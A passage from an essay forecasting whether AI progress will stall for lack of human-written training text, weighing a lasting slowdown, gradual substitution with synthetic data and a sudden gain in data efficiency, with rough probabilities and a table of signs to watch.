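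**A lasting slowdown** would start like the scenario but have no breakthrough. Substitutes for human text bring little, investors lose patience, and developers use their chips to serve customers with models that improve slowly. This path is more likely if Nesov is right about funding and Depue is right that new skills need new human data. Commercial demand could still keep developers going for years, because they can sell existing models to many more people. A commenter on *The Data Wall is Important* argued that money would run out before text, since public text, if repeated, is enough for training runs costing $100 billion.

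**A sudden gain in data efficiency.** Someone finds a way to learn far more from existing text. Humans learn much more efficiently than models do, so there is a lot of room for improvement. Under the scaling law, a method that made text go ten times as far would support 100 times the compute, or nearly three years of growth at the recent rate. In late 2024 a commenter on *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* thought that developers already had more than enough compute and data for human-level AI and lacked only the algorithms.

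A gain in data efficiency could come with or without a text shortage. If it came during one, it would release the same backlog as a synthetic-data breakthrough, and outsiders might not be able to tell the two apart. It would help less than a synthetic-data breakthrough with skills that nobody has written about.

As a rough illustration, the middle values of the inputs are consistent with probabilities of about 75% for gradual substitution, 15% for a lasting slowdown, 8% for a sudden gain in data efficiency and 2% for the full scenario. The ranking of these outcomes is better supported than the exact percentages.

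### Signs to watch

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Chip rents fall while new data centres keep opening | Higher odds: capacity is growing faster than good uses for it |
| Gains from RLVR level off at several developers for a year | Higher odds: the main alternative use is losing value |
| A method fails in small models but works well in large ones | Higher odds: developers may have overlooked others like it |
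| One developer stays ahead for many months | Higher odds: it may have a method that its rivals lack |
| Each new model uses more synthetic data and improves at the usual pace | Lower odds: substitution is gradual |
| Spending on human data approaches $100 billion a year | Lower odds: developers are buying their way out |
| Investors cut funding soon after progress slows | Lower odds: a lasting slowdown is more likely |
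| A model matches its rivals after training on a tenth of the text | Higher odds of a sudden gain in data efficiency |

Most of the available signs in 2026 pointed away from the scenario. Chip rents rose early in the year, models kept improving, and no developer held the lead for long. But the leading companies do not publish what would be the most useful evidence, which is how much each extra unit of pretraining compute still improves a frontier model. Outsiders would probably notice a text shortage only after it had begun to slow improvement in new models.
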